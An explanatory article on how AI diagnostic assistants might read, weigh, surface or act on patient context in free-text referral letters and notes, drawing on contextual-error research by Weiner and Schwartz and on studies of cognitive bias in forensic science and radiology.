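# How AI diagnostic assistants should handle patient context found only in free-text notes

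## What free-text notes say about patients, and what an AI assistant can do with it

A diagnostic assistant is an AI system that reads a patient's data and offers a clinician findings, possible diagnoses or next steps. Such systems used to work mainly on images, laboratory values and coded entries. Large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can read and write prose, now let them use the rest of the record, including referral letters, progress notes and discharge summaries. Most of that text is about disease, but some is about the patient's life. A note might mention that a man sleeps in his car or that a woman dreads anaesthetics. People disagree about what an assistant should do with such a passage. It could show the passage to the clinician beside the findings, let it affect the diagnosis, or ignore it.

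Patient context is difficult to handle partly because health records store most of it as free text. The term means a patient's emotional state, social circumstances and practical situation, so far as they affect care. It overlaps with the social determinants of health, which are living conditions such as housing, work, transport and social support, but it also includes fear, grief and practical concerns such as who will look after the dog. Structured data sit in coded fields, such as a date of birth, a potassium result, a drug and its dose, or a diagnosis picked from a list. Each entry has a fixed meaning, so software can count it and compare it across patients. Free-text (or unstructured) notes are prose, and their meaning depends on who wrote them and why.

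Codes exist for some of this. The classification that Dutch general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors) use has a chapter for social problems. *Informative value of referral letters from general practice* (Aydin, Crone and colleagues, 2021) examined 723 letters from GPs to a child mental health clinic and found that fewer than half carried any code from the referring doctor. Most of those codes were psychological. When the researchers coded the prose themselves, they had to invent labels for bullying, self-harm and school attendance problems, which came up often and had no code in the system. *A descriptive analysis of GP referrals to a Model 4 emergency department* (Fortin, Scott and colleagues, 2026) describes Ireland's electronic referral form, which has fields for demographics, clinical history, examination findings, medications, allergies, investigations and the reason for referral.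 A GP who wants the hospital to know that a patient lives alone has to type it into one of those fields.

### What a referral letter is for

Doctors write referral letters to ask another doctor or service to take on part of a patient's care, and the letter is often the first information the receiving team has about the patient. In Scotland, specialists read every GP referral letter to choose the care pathway, according to NHS England's *Using intelligent automation to improve the triage and referral management pathway*, and one gastroenterology service in Lothian receives 16,000 new referrals a year.

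Referral letters do more than help specialists decide whom to see first. In *Improving the letters we write*, McConnell, Butow and Tattersall (1999) interviewed and surveyed Australian cancer specialists, who described four uses for the letter. It gives the background and the reason for referral, makes the specialist less likely to overlook something relevant, prevents duplicate tests and focuses the history-taking, and lays the ground for continuing care and communication between the doctors. Different uses call for different information. An oncologist who will treat a patient for a year may need to know a good deal about the patient's home, while a doctor who has two minutes to decide how soon to see that patient needs very little.

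### How often letters carry social and emotional information

McConnell's team also compared the information oncologists wanted in referral letters with what the letters contained. They checked 89 letters to six medical oncologists at two Sydney hospitals for 27 kinds of information. They then asked 113 medical and 43 radiation oncologists across Australia which of the 27 they would like to have in most or all cases.

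| Item | Medical oncologists who want it | Radiation oncologists who want it | Letters that contain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional diagnosis | 88% | 98% | 89% |
| Concerns about psychiatric or social problems | 76% | 78% | 3% |
| Factors that count against particular treatments or arrangements | 85% | 100% | 6% |
| How the patient is coping | 48% | 63% | 7% |
| Employment and home situation | 44% | 43% | 16% |
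| Family history of cancer | 39% | 52% | 3% |

The gap is wide, but the figures overstate it, because a letter counts as lacking an item whether the doctor forgot it or had nothing to report. Most of the oncologists wanted to know if a patient needed an interpreter, and only one of the 89 letters mentioned this, but presumably most of the patients spoke English. Many patients may likewise have had no psychiatric or social problem worth mentioning. This doesn't explain why only six letters mentioned coping, since everyone with cancer copes well or badly. Doctors also shared some context outside the letters, and most of the oncologists said they would like a telephone call about sensitive information or psychological issues that might affect whether the patient kept to treatment. The sample is also old, and 77% of the letters came from surgeons and other specialists, who may know less than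 a GP about a patient's home life.

The same study suggests that recipients wanted more of only some kinds of information. Of the oncologists' reply letters, 70% included a social history, which only 24% of surgeons and 50% of GPs wanted in most cases. Just one of the 99 replies raised a concern about psychiatric or social problems, which 59% of surgeons and 83% of GPs wanted. Recipients were apparently less interested in routine details about occupation and household than in whether anyone was worried about the patient.

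Letters to mental health services do somewhat better. Aydin and colleagues gave each letter up to five codes in order of importance. A social problem was the first code in 3.6% of letters, the second in 15.6% and the third in 13.1%. One letter can contain several social problems, so the share with at least one is between 16% and 38%. The reason for referral averaged 59 words, and the shortest was two words. *Diagnostic information in GP referral letters to a memory clinic* found that letters to a Dutch memory clinic also varied, from nearly empty to very detailed.

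Doctors also misjudge what they have passed on. Bouton, Fayolle and colleagues (2025), in *Improving frequency and content of referral correspondence between general practitioners and psychiatrists*, surveyed GPs and psychiatrists in western France between 2014 and 2016. The psychiatrists reported that more than 80% of letters omitted how willing the patient was to see a psychiatrist, which they particularly needed to know. The GPs said they mentioned it more than half the time. Both groups answered from memory, few of them replied, and they were not necessarily writing to each other, so the true figure could lie anywhere between the two estimates.

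When patients help decide what a referral letter should contain, the letter includes their own view. Hartveit, Thorsen and colleagues (2013), in *Recommended content of referral letters from general practitioners*, brought together 19 Norwegian clinicians, managers and patient representatives, who proposed 174 pieces of information for a mental health referral and cut them to 40. Their seven headings included "Case history and social situation" and "The patient's assessment".

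Many letters will contain no patient context, and an AI system can infer little from its absence. An assistant makes a mistake if it reports "no social concerns" because the GP wrote 59 words about something else.

### Systems that read notes in 2026

Chart summaries are the most common use. Epic, whose record software many American hospitals use, said its summary feature was used over 16 million times a month in early 2026. In March, UNC Health (2026), a hospital network in North Carolina, began a phased rollout of Evidently, which summarizes Epic records together with scanned documents. Staff can also use it to process referrals. Because summaries leave things out, these tools already determine, many times a day, whether a line about a patient's home life reaches the doctor.

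The innovation institute at Duke University's health system, DIHI (2026), built a generator that compiles what the hospital knows about a patient's health-related social needs and writes a note at discharge. It produced notes for 13,491 hospitalizations between its launch on 1 November 2025 and the institute's report in July 2026. Clinicians rated the notes' quality above 4.75 out of 5 on average, but these ratings don't measure whether the notes changed anyone's care.

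Referral triage is the use that works most directly from the referral letter. *Mayo Clinic triages patient referrals with AI* (Becker's Hospital Review) describes a generative system that pulls information from multiple referral documents, summarizes it for staff to check, and flags urgent cases. The clinic used to process faxed referrals by hand. Published research lags behind such products. *Systematic literature review and narrative synthesis* (Lim Fung, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) found ten studies of language software for outpatient triage up to February 2024. Eight had reached only the prototype stage. One tool was running in a Chilean hospital, where it found 87 mislabelled referrals among 4,472 in seven months. Nearly all of these studies predate the models now in use.

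Chat assistants let clinicians ask questions about a patient's record. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes one that a European university hospital runs on its own servers. It draws on structured data, clinical documents and medical literature. In the five months after its hospital-wide launch, 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations with it, mostly for summaries, information retrieval and help with drafting. OpenAI's ChatGPT for Healthcare gained an integration with Epic in September 2026, and *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration* (Bruce, 2026) reports five health system leaders' reactions to it.

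AI that reads images together with notes is less mature. A vision-language model takes both images and text, so in principle it can read a scan along with the referral letter, but actual products tend to handle the two separately. Penn Medicine's *Chart Hero* is a chart-reading assistant that its developers tried out with breast imaging radiologists, who otherwise search the record by hand to summarize earlier outside studies. In *ConfTriage* (2026), LLMs used written descriptions of lung nodules' features on the scan to judge whether the nodules were malignant. The system handled 76.5% of cases without any image-trained model, but its text described only the nodule, not the patient.

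### A letter about a lung nodule

An invented case shows what such a system would be missing. A GP refers a woman of 58 to a chest clinic after a CT scan, which builds up a picture of the body in slices:

> Thank you for seeing this 58-year-old woman, whose CT shows a 9 mm lung nodule. She has not slept for three weeks and is frightened because her brother died of lung cancer. She cares alone for her husband, who has dementia. She is a rather anxious lady.

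A nodule is a small rounded spot. Many are harmless but some are early cancers, so the clinic will have to choose between watching it with further scans and taking a tissue sample (a biopsy). Her coded record might include her age, sex and smoking status, and show that she had a scan. Everything after the letter's first sentence could easily appear only in free text.

The sleeplessness may be a symptom, if a cough, pain or depression is keeping her awake, or it may be a reaction to the news. The GP does not mention whether it began before or after she heard about the scan, and asking the patient would help a lot in determining the cause.

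Her fear and her brother's death appear in the same sentence but are different kinds of information. The death is family history, which belongs in an assessment of lung cancer risk regardless of how she feels about it. The fear is an emotion that the GP reports along with a reason for it.

The patient cares for her husband alone, which may well determine whether she comes in for a biopsy, though it has no bearing on whether the nodule is malignant. Missing the appointment would be a contextual red flag, a sign that something in her life may be affecting her care. Her husband's dependence on her would be the contextual factor behind it. If a plan overlooks this factor and is wrong for her as a result, researchers call it a contextual error.

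"A rather anxious lady" is the GP's judgement of her character. It adds no event or symptom to what came before, and it could lead the next reader to discount what she reports. That brings it close to stigmatizing language, which is wording that doubts, blames or belittles a patient. The word "anxious" would also be weak evidence for a diagnosis. Aydin and colleagues studied GPs' letters about children and found that just over half of those suggesting anxiety, depression or trauma led to a diagnosis of that kind, even though those GPs were proposing a diagnosis.

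### Reading, weighing, surfacing and acting

An assistant can do four separate things with any of these items. Reading means understanding the item correctly, including whom it concerns. A system that recorded dementia as the woman's own would misread the note and carry the error into every later step. Weighing means letting the item change the diagnosis or the recommendation. A tester can detect weighing with a counterfactual pair, two versions of the case that differ in one chosen detail, such as whether the brother is mentioned, and check whether the output changes. Surfacing means showing the item to the clinician, whether or not the assistant weighed it. Acting means going further, such as by booking a visit, sending a message or writing to the record.

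People often run these together under the question of whether AI should "use" the notes. For the woman with the nodule, a reasonable first set of answers looks like this:

| Item | Read | Weigh | Surface | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sleep for three weeks | Yes, with the duration | Not until someone has asked about the cause | Yes, as an open question | No |
| Brother died of lung cancer | Yes, as family history | Yes, in the estimate of cancer risk | Yes, beside the estimate | Add it to the coded history once a clinician confirms it |
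| Frightened | Yes, as a reported emotion | Not in the estimate | Arguable | No |
| Cares alone for her husband | Yes, and the dementia is his | Only in planning the biopsy | Yes, before anyone books it | Perhaps, with her agreement |
| "A rather anxious lady" | Yes, as the GP's opinion | No | Doubtful | No |

Clinicians could disagree with several of these cells, but a single answer for a whole row or column would be hard to defend. The caring role shows why even "weigh" must be applied carefully. The role should not change the probability of cancer, but it may properly change the recommendation about where and when to do the biopsy. An assistant that gives only one overall output, such as "urgent" or "routine", cannot separate the probability from the recommendation.

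Duke's discharge notes surface social needs without feeding them into any diagnosis. It is more worrying when an assistant weighs context without surfacing it. If the GP's remark about anxiety nudged an assistant towards a less serious explanation, and the assistant displayed only its conclusion, the chest physician would rely on the GP's opinion without knowing it.

Some developers tell the model in its prompt how to weigh patient context. *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals* (Roberts, 2026) tested 23 LLMs on twenty referrals that a rheumatologist had written for the study. The models had to place each referral in one of five urgency categories, from within a day to within a year, and four rheumatologists supplied the reference answers. The simple prompt contained little more than the task. The advanced prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, gave examples of conditions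 for most of the categories, and told the model to be "ruthless in completely ignoring pain severity, psychological or social impacts". Under the advanced prompt, the weaker models largely caught up with the stronger ones, and the variance in accuracy between models fell 5.3-fold. The best models matched the specialists on 18 of the 20 cases, although some models still gave patients too low a priority.

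Roberts changed several parts of the prompt at once, so the experiment cannot show that ignoring the social material made the models better. The rheumatologists had also followed the same principle as the models, which was to choose the longest wait that risked neither death nor permanent damage. Distress matters little under that principle, so disregarding it does little harm to a model's performance.

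The instruction is defensible as a rule for ordering a queue, because a frightened patient with a harmless condition should not delay a calm one who is about to lose her sight. But the advanced prompt asked only for a category and a brief explanation of why the patient could not wait longer. The instruction covers how context should affect priority, but it also unintentionally keeps that context from reaching staff. If a chest clinic had used a version of this prompt on the woman's letter, she might have received the right priority, but whoever arranged her biopsy would not have learned about her husband.

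Mistakes are hardest to correct when the assistant acts on its own, because no clinician checks its reading of the letter first. Suppose it asks social services to send a sitter for the patient's husband on the day of her biopsy. That might be what she needs, but it would also tell a public agency that he cannot be left alone, and nothing in the GP's letter indicates that she wants them to know. The assistant could instead remind whoever telephones her about the appointment to ask who could stay with him that day. This would have most of the same benefit and leave the choice with her.

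## The case for showing patient context to the clinician

The most developed argument for showing clinicians patient context comes from Saul Weiner, a physician at the University of Illinois Chicago and the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), and Alan Schwartz, who works in medical education at the same university. They began this work before language models could read clinical notes, and they studied what doctors do in the consulting room. They mainly argue that a medically correct plan can still be wrong for the person who has to follow it.

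### Contextual error and the four steps

Weiner (2021), in *Contextualizing care*, divides the information behind a clinical decision into four types: the patient's clinical state, the research evidence, the patient's preferences and the patient's context. His twelve domains of context include money, competing responsibilities, social support and emotional state. A contextual error occurs when the plan is wrong because the doctor overlooked one of these domains, even if the doctor read every test correctly and followed the guideline. Weiner classes this as a true medical error because the usual definition of medical error includes using a wrong plan to achieve an aim.

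Weiner calls the way to avoid such errors "contextualizing care", which has four steps. *Effect of Electronic Health Record Clinical Decision Support on Contextualization of Care* (Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2022) illustrates them with a patient who injects insulin and whose diabetes is no longer under control. The clinician first notices the loss of control, which is the contextual red flag, and then asks the patient about it. The answer reveals that the patient's eyesight is failing, which is the contextual factor. Finally, the clinician changes the plan to fit, for example by prescribing prefilled syringes. A clinician who didn't ask would probably raise the dose, but the patient would still measure it inaccurately because they cannot read the markings on the syringe.

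A 62-year-old Spanish-speaking woman with kidney failure came to an emergency department four times in six months, each time dangerously ill because she had missed dialysis. The doctors stabilized her competently, told her not to miss dialysis again and wrote in her record that she was "noncompliant". No one asked why she was missing it until her fourth admission, when a medical student did so through an interpreter. She was looking after a grandson who also had a kidney condition. His clinic was at the medical centre, several miles north of her home, and her dialysis unit was to the south. The transit van she relied on would take her to either place but not from one to the other, so she missed dialysis whenever he needed care. A social worker moved her dialysis to the medical centre, and a year later her chart showed no further missed sessions.

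Clinicians may fail to ask about the red flag, or they may learn the factor behind it but leave that factor out of the plan. These failures do not always lead to an error, because some red flags are false alarms and some patients explain the cause unprompted. But Weiner argues that clinicians should not rely on patients to volunteer the explanation, because patients cannot be expected to know which parts of their lives matter medically.

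### The argument as it applies to an AI assistant

An assistant that reads the whole record could help clinicians notice red flags and, if someone has already written down the reason for one, show them that reason too. The case for having it do so rests on five premises, some better supported by evidence than others.

| Premise | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| Context often decides whether a care plan works | Well supported, though mainly by observational studies |
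| Clinicians often miss it | Established by an experiment and by recordings of real visits |
| The notes contain it | True of many red flags, less often of the factors behind them |
| An assistant can find it and report it faithfully | Depends on tests of the models |
| Showing it to clinicians will change care | Depends on trials in clinics |

### How often doctors miss context

The evidence that doctors miss context is the strongest part of the case, because some of it is experimental. *Contextual errors and failures in individualizing patient care* (Weiner, Schwartz, Weaver et al., 2010) reports a study in which eight actors posing as ordinary patients made 399 visits to 111 internal medicine physicians between April 2007 and April 2009. The physicians worked at 14 practices, including academic clinics, community practices and VA facilities.

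The actors worked from four scripts, each with four variants. In every variant the patient gave one hint of a possible medical complication and one of a possible difficulty in the patient's life. The variants differed in what the doctor would learn by following up. In the asthma script, for instance, the complication was acid reflux, and the difficulty was that the patient had lost his insurance and could not afford his inhaler.

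| Variant | What the doctor's questions could reveal | Visits with an error-free plan |
|---|---|---|
| Uncomplicated | Nothing that changes the plan | 73% |
| Biomedically complicated | A medical factor, such as reflux | 38% |
| Contextually complicated | A life circumstance, such as the cost of the inhaler | 22% |
| Both complications | Both factors | 9% |

In the uncomplicated variant both hints were false alarms, so a doctor who ignored them could still produce a perfect plan. The fall from 73% to 22% therefore shows how seldom doctors departed from the standard plan when the patient's circumstances required it. Doctors did follow up 51% of the contextual hints, compared with 63% of the medical ones. Asking was usually necessary for an error-free plan, but many doctors who asked still got the plan wrong.

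*Listening for What Matters* (Weiner, 2016) describes how doctors responded when the man with asthma remarked, "Boy, it's been tough since I lost my job." One doctor said he was sorry to hear it, commented on the economy and asked about allergies. The patient left with a higher dose of a drug he already could not afford and a referral for lung function tests. Another doctor asked whether losing the job was affecting his health care, learned about the cost and switched him to a cheaper generic. The actor took this case to 50 physicians, and only about 30% gave him a plan that dealt with the reason for his symptoms.

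A second script is closer to a diagnostic assistant's work because the context explains the symptom. A 72-year-old man in old, ill-fitting clothes was losing weight. He had lost his job as a security guard, had been homeless on and off and got a good meal only about three times a week. Some doctors, who had not asked about food, ordered a CT scan, a colonoscopy and blood tests to look for cancer. Only 37% of the plans addressed his lack of food. Cancer is still possible, but a doctor who knows he is going hungry can treat the likelier cause first and see whether his weight recovers.

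The researchers behind the 22% figure used only four scripts and built an opportunity for error into every visit, so it does not measure how often doctors succeed in everyday practice. Recordings of real appointments suggest that doctors fail less often. From these, Weiner estimates that effective care depends on context in about 40% of outpatient visits and that physicians overlook it in about 40% of those, or roughly one visit in six overall. In *Contextualizing Care*, an article for the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, he gives a similar figure of about 15%.

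### Whether attention to context improves outcomes

In the actor study, the right plan was written into the script. *Patient-Centered Decision Making and Health Care Outcomes* (Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2013) examined whether adapting a plan helps real patients. At two VA clinics, 774 patients agreed to carry concealed audio recorders into appointments with 139 resident physicians, who had consented in advance. Reviewers compared the recordings with the medical records and found 548 red flags in 403 visits.

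The residents asked about 32% of the flags overall, including nearly half of the medication lapses but only 17% of the missed appointments and 9% of the missed tests. Perhaps residents see a missed appointment as a matter for the front desk, although it may be the clearest sign that something in a patient's life is interfering with their care.

The reviewers confirmed an underlying factor for 208 of the flags, either because the resident asked or because the patient brought it up. Residents adapted the plan to 123 of these factors. A coder who did not know what the resident had done then checked the patient's record for up to nine months to see whether the original problem had improved. Outcomes were available for 157 factors. The problem improved in 68 of the 96 cases with an adapted plan (71%) and in 28 of the 61 without one (46%). After adjustment for differences such as the clinic and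 the resident's year of training, the odds of improvement were 3.7 times as high with an adapted plan. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.2 to 11.4, so the benefit could be modest or very large.

Because patients were not randomly assigned to receive an adapted plan, this observational comparison cannot show that adapting the plan caused the improvement. Residents may have adapted plans mostly when the problem was easy to fix, and those problems might have improved anyway. Patients who talk openly about a difficulty at home may also be more determined to get better. Good doctors may both adapt their plans and do everything else well, but results did not cluster by physician, which is some evidence against this explanation.

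The measure of success was also lenient. Any fall in blood pressure counted as improvement, as did keeping the next appointment after a run of missed ones. The patients at these clinics were 98% men, with an average age of 62, so the size of the benefit may differ elsewhere.

Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) found almost the same gap in a much larger study, *Evaluation of a Patient-Collected Audio Audit and Feedback Quality Improvement Program*, which analysed 4,496 recordings of visits to 666 clinicians at six VA centres. Problems improved after 73% of the adapted plans and 46% of the others. The agreement between the two studies makes chance an unlikely explanation, but neither assigned plans at random, so both could share the same biases. Weiner and colleagues convert their result into a "number needed to treat" of six, meaning that clinicians would have to adapt six plans to improve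 one red flag. That term is meant for treatments with a known causal effect. Using it here assumes that adapting the plans caused the improvement, which the comparison does not establish.

Part of the larger study was closer to an experiment. Clinicians received regular feedback on how well they attended to context, and four of the six centres started in random order. The share of contextual factors that clinicians addressed rose from 67% to 72%. Hospitalizations among their patients fell from 19.0% at baseline to 16.5% under the most intensive form of feedback, while emergency visits did not change. This is encouraging evidence that attention to context affects health. However, a five-point rise in adapted plans seems small to account for the drop in hospitalizations, and the feedback may have changed other things about the clinics.

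Weiner and Schwartz led all of these studies. *Uncharted territory* disclosed that the two men owned a consulting company that offered performance checks by actors, though it had not yet earned any fees. The studies' findings are consistent, and it is plausible that context matters, but confirmation from an unconnected group would strengthen the estimates of how much it matters.

### Whether the notes contain it

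The AI version of the argument differs from Weiner and Schwartz's here, because they have often stressed how little context the record holds. Weiner and colleagues explained in 2020 that a doctor who raises the dose of an insulin the patient can't afford will write a perfectly reasonable note. The note cannot mention the cost, because the doctor never learned of it. Schwartz and colleagues estimated that errors of all kinds in the 399 actor visits would have cost about $174,000. A reviewer with only the medical records could have detected errors accounting for $8,745 of that, or 5%.

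Red flags are easier to find than the factors behind them. In the 2013 study, reviewers looked for flags first in the medical record, which showed missed appointments, unfilled prescriptions and worsening test results. Much of this is coded data, which simple rules can pick out without a language model. In 2022, Weiner and colleagues combined such rules with a questionnaire that patients answered before their visits. The rules found at least one flag in 62% of the 452 visits, and the questionnaire alone found flags in another 30%.

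Specialists seem to depend even more on conversation. The interview study *On paper it was a surgical success* collected 25 cases in which specialists had taken context into account. In 72% of them, a red flag came from something the patient said, most often resistance to a treatment option. An assistant that reads the notes before the appointment cannot find a patient's reluctance about a treatment nobody has proposed yet.

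So the premise holds only in a narrower form. The record often shows that something is wrong, but it gives the reason only if an earlier clinician asked and wrote down the answer. Referral letters are a promising place to look for these reasons, though the Sydney oncology letters suggest that most will have none. The GP who wrote about the woman with the lung nodule had learned that she cares alone for her husband. If an assistant passes that on, the chest clinic can use the information without having to ask her for it.

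An assistant can still be useful when the record contains only the red flag. In the dialysis case, it would have found nothing about the grandson, but it could have listed the four admissions together and pointed out that nobody had recorded why the patient was missing treatment. That would have directed the doctors to ask her why, whereas repeating the word "noncompliant" would have suggested that they already knew.

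### Contextual errors in AI models

*Scaling medical AI across clinical contexts*, published by Michelle Li, Marinka Zitnik and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, applies the idea of contextual error to AI. In the article, the term means an output that appears plausible but misses critical information about the patient or the situation. A model that recommended more insulin for the patient with failing eyesight would make the same mistake as a doctor who did so. The article is a perspective, a format for arguing a position, and Li and colleagues did not run an experiment or measure how often models make such errors.

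An earlier version, *One Patient, Many Contexts* (Li, Reis and colleagues, 2025), gives two causes. First, a model trained on data from a particular hospital, region or population performs worse where patients and practices differ. Second, many models learn from general medical literature, benchmark questions and narrow tasks, which leave out much of the complexity of real care.

The second cause has more to do with a patient's fears or family duties. An exam question usually supplies every fact needed to answer it. An exam version of the asthma script would either state that the man could not afford his inhaler or leave out his job. A model trained and tested on such questions gets little practice at following up on a passing remark. This explanation is reasonable but needs testing, and a model might learn the habit from other material.

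As a remedy, Li and Zitnik's team proposes "context switching", in which a model would adjust its reasoning to the specialty, population, available data and user at the time of use, without retraining. Developers now adapt models mostly by training them further on local data, writing careful instructions or connecting them to a reference library. These methods all take preparation, and nobody can prepare for every combination of patient and clinic. A model that could switch contexts might classify a tumour from tissue slides when they were available, and from laboratory values and clinical notes when they were not. It might also word the same advice differently for a specialist and for a patient. The team thinks this will require training data that carry signals about context, models that can detect a change of setting, and evaluations that deliberately vary the setting.

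Li and colleagues use "context" much more broadly than Weiner does. Their first scenario is a rare disease that affects both the nerves and the lungs, with two specialists who each see only the symptoms in their own field. The second is a risk score that fits some countries better than others. Only the third involves an individual patient's circumstances. A patient who has missed routine visits and never followed up a referral to oncology arrives at an emergency department with severe symptoms. The clinician makes a contextual error by reminding the patient to book the appointment, because the patient may live far away, lack transport or childcare, or be unable to take time off work. A model could become very good at switching between specialties and countries without getting any better at cases like this one.

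The proposed solution to the third scenario is also weaker than what Weiner would recommend. The authors suggest a personalized chatbot that monitors the patient's symptoms at home and reports to the medical team. This might catch a deterioration, but it would not get the patient to the oncologist. They list several possible obstacles, but their solution doesn't have anyone find out which one applies. Weiner's second step is to ask the patient, which would show whether they need, for example, bus fare or a childminder.

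Context switching can help with only part of the problem. Li and colleagues attribute contextual errors to context that is "missing or misunderstood", and they describe context switching as flexible use of what a model already knows. That could correct a misunderstanding, but if the record does not contain the reason for the missed appointments, a model can at best recognize that the reason is missing. The perspective therefore gives good grounds for wanting assistants that handle context well, but only tests of existing models can show whether they find it in real notes and report it accurately.

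### Whether showing it would change the plan

The 2013 recordings suggest that information alone may not change care. Reviewers counted a factor only when it came up during the visit, so the residents had the chance to hear all 208, but they left 85 (41%) out of the plan. Showing context on a screen addresses clinicians' failure to ask about it more directly than their failure to use it.

Clinicians might respond better to a display of patient context than to a patient's remark, which they can miss among everything else said in the appointment. If a patient has lost a job, for example, an assistant could show that fact beside the prescription it affects. When Weiner and colleagues tested a similar display in a randomized trial, clinicians adapted more of their plans to patients' circumstances, but patients' outcomes did not improve.

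Weiner uses the actor recordings to answer doctors' frequent objection that they have no time to consider patient context. In the recordings, doctors who adapted their plans took no longer on average than those who did not. Their questions lengthened the early part of the visit, but they made up the time later by not having to discuss tests and treatments the patient did not need. This finding is about conversation, so it is weak evidence of how long it takes to read and check an assistant's output.

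That time will depend on how selective the assistant is. *Context factors in clinical decision-making* (Schuler, Jung and colleagues, 2025) gathered 946 factors from 84 studies of what influences doctors' decisions. Many concerned the doctor's own characteristics, and an influence on a decision is not necessarily a good reason for it. Clinicians would soon learn to ignore a screen that displayed everything of possible relevance. The four steps suggest showing context only when it may explain something that has gone wrong or obstruct something the clinician is about to do.

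IHI's *Contextualizing Care* describes a woman who was due to have weight-loss surgery and whom the resident considered low risk. On the way to her room, the resident told the senior doctor that the patient was looking forward to taking better care of her son. The resident had assumed this was a point in favour of the operation. The senior doctor asked her about it and learned that her son was dying of muscular dystrophy and that she alone lifted him in and out of bed. Because of earlier abdominal surgery, she would need an open operation, after which she could not lift anything heavy for 40 days. She and the doctor agreed to postpone it. The plan changed because a second doctor heard the remark and asked what it meant.

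## The case for holding patient context back

The remark about the woman's son was useful because it reached a doctor who was deciding whether to operate. A radiologist reading her scan could not have used it, and a clerk confirming her appointment had no need to know that her son was dying. There are three main worries about showing context: it may sway a judgement that should rest on the findings, reach people the patient never meant to tell, or raise a problem that nobody present can address. These worries rest on different premises and call for different designs.

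### Reading the findings before the context

Forensic scientists have studied the worry about bias in the most detail. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* summarizes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements of the same prints after researchers led them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. A confession has no bearing on whether two prints look alike, but an examiner who knows of one expects a match. In *Sequential Unmasking*, Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008) warned that this bias is especially likely when the data are ambiguous and the irrelevant information "engages emotions or desires". A small lung nodule read alongside a letter about a frightened woman fits that description fairly well.

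Itiel Dror, who studies how experts make decisions, argues that good intentions do not protect people from bias. In *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025), he explains that expectations shape what people notice before they are aware of it, that experts are as susceptible as novices, and that trying to suppress a bias can strengthen it. *Bias is persistent* (Oberlader and Verschuere, 2025) cites a similar finding about jurors, from a meta-analysis covering 8,474 people in which inadmissible evidence influenced verdicts despite instructions to ignore it.

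Dror's remedy is therefore to control what examiners know and when they learn it. Irrelevant information should not reach them at all. Relevant information that could bias them should come late, and Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, set out a procedure for this called linear sequential unmasking:

1. The examiner studies the mark from the crime scene on its own and documents its features.
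2. The examiner records how confident they are in that analysis.
3. Only then does the examiner see the suspect's print.
4. The examiner may revise the first analysis, but within limits. A laboratory might cap the number of changes, allow additions but no deletions, or require a second, blind review before anyone alters a judgement made with high confidence.

An expanded version of the procedure ranks all the information in a case by three criteria. CSAFE (2025), a forensic statistics centre, defines these as biasing power (how strongly an item pushes the analyst towards a conclusion), objectivity (how consistently different analysts would interpret it) and relevance to the task. In the letter about the lung nodule, the brother's death is objective and relevant to the risk of cancer, so the reader should learn of it soon after examining the scan. "A rather anxious lady" is subjective, has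 little relevance and could easily bias the reader, so it should come last or not at all.

Radiologists have long debated whether to look at a scan before reading the patient's history. Griscom (2002), in *A suggestion*, urged colleagues to look at the images first, and Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, also recommends this order. In *Cognitive Biases in Diagnostic Radiology*, a news article from the Radiological Society of North America, Karen Lee of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center recommends approaching a scan with "a clean slate", while David Larson of Stanford counts reviewing all the available information, including the history, among the best defences against error. Radiologists can follow both recommendations by reading the history after they look at the images.

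*The Impact of Clinical History on Mammographic Interpretations* (Elmore, 1997) tested how a patient's history affects radiologists' readings. Ten radiologists read mammograms from 100 women twice, five months apart, once with the clinical history and once with only the woman's age. When the history contained a warning sign, such as a lump or a relative with breast cancer, they recommended more follow-up tests for women who did not have cancer. When the history contained no warning sign, they recommended fewer follow-up tests for women who had cancer. The researchers also attached false histories to five of the cases, and on average four of the ten radiologists changed an earlier diagnosis to fit the false history.

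In a 1996 University of Washington press release, *Interpreting mammograms*, Elmore described radiologists as "much less accurate" when they knew the patient's history. The published result is milder, since the history raised or lowered their suspicion but didn't change their overall accuracy. Her team recommended that radiologists form a preliminary conclusion from the film before reading the history, which the team thought should always be available.

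However, some of the context in a referral letter, such as the brother's lung cancer and possibly the woman's sleeplessness, is diagnostic evidence. The systematic review *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* includes an experiment in which readers identified subtle fractures more accurately when the history pointed to the site. In another, a tentative diagnosis helped readers detect complex lesions on chest X-rays but not simple nodules. A third found no significant difference between readings with and without the history. These experiments involved clinical information, so they provide little evidence about the effect of a patient's fear or family duties.

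Dror accepts the objection. In *History information management strategy for minimising biases and noise* (2023), Shimizu and Dror apply his method to taking a medical history. They say a diagnostician should know the patient's family history, worries about the symptoms, family structure and economic status. A patient with little access to health care, for example, may have untreated diabetes or tuberculosis. They want doctors to take in this information in a better order, but acknowledge that the procedure can be time-consuming and needs further research.

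Reading the history later helps only if there is something else to examine first, such as a scan or a tissue slide. When a patient sees a GP because she cannot sleep, there is no scan, and her own account is most of the evidence.

It is also unclear how well holding context back until after a first assessment protects the final judgement. Oberlader and Verschuere had 308 people, most with no experience of the task, score a fictional offender on a standard scale for the risk of reoffending and then decide how closely to follow the score. Irrelevant details about him led them to depart from the score, whether they read those details before or after scoring.

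Kukucka and Quigley-McBride objected that Dror's method excludes irrelevant details altogether rather than delaying them. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, answer that forensic psychologists often have little guidance on what is irrelevant. The same is true of doctors reading a letter. The critics also pointed out that the researchers had told everyone the correct score before the final judgement, so the experiment could not show whether a blind first reading is more accurate. It does suggest that people can drift away from a sound first result.

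*Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* (Dror, Wolf and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar drift. Participants judging how someone came to die of a single gunshot wound changed the conclusions they drew from the autopsy to fit the surrounding circumstances. They may have been right to, because the autopsy contributes relatively little to that judgement in such cases.

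Unlike a radiologist who has already read the letter, an AI assistant can analyse the scan without it, save the result, and then run again with the family history added. The chest physician could then compare the two estimates to see how much the letter changed the result. Researchers have already used blinded reading to prepare data for AI. In *Creation and validation of a chest X-ray dataset with eye-tracking*, a radiologist reported on 1,083 chest X-rays without seeing the reason for the examination.

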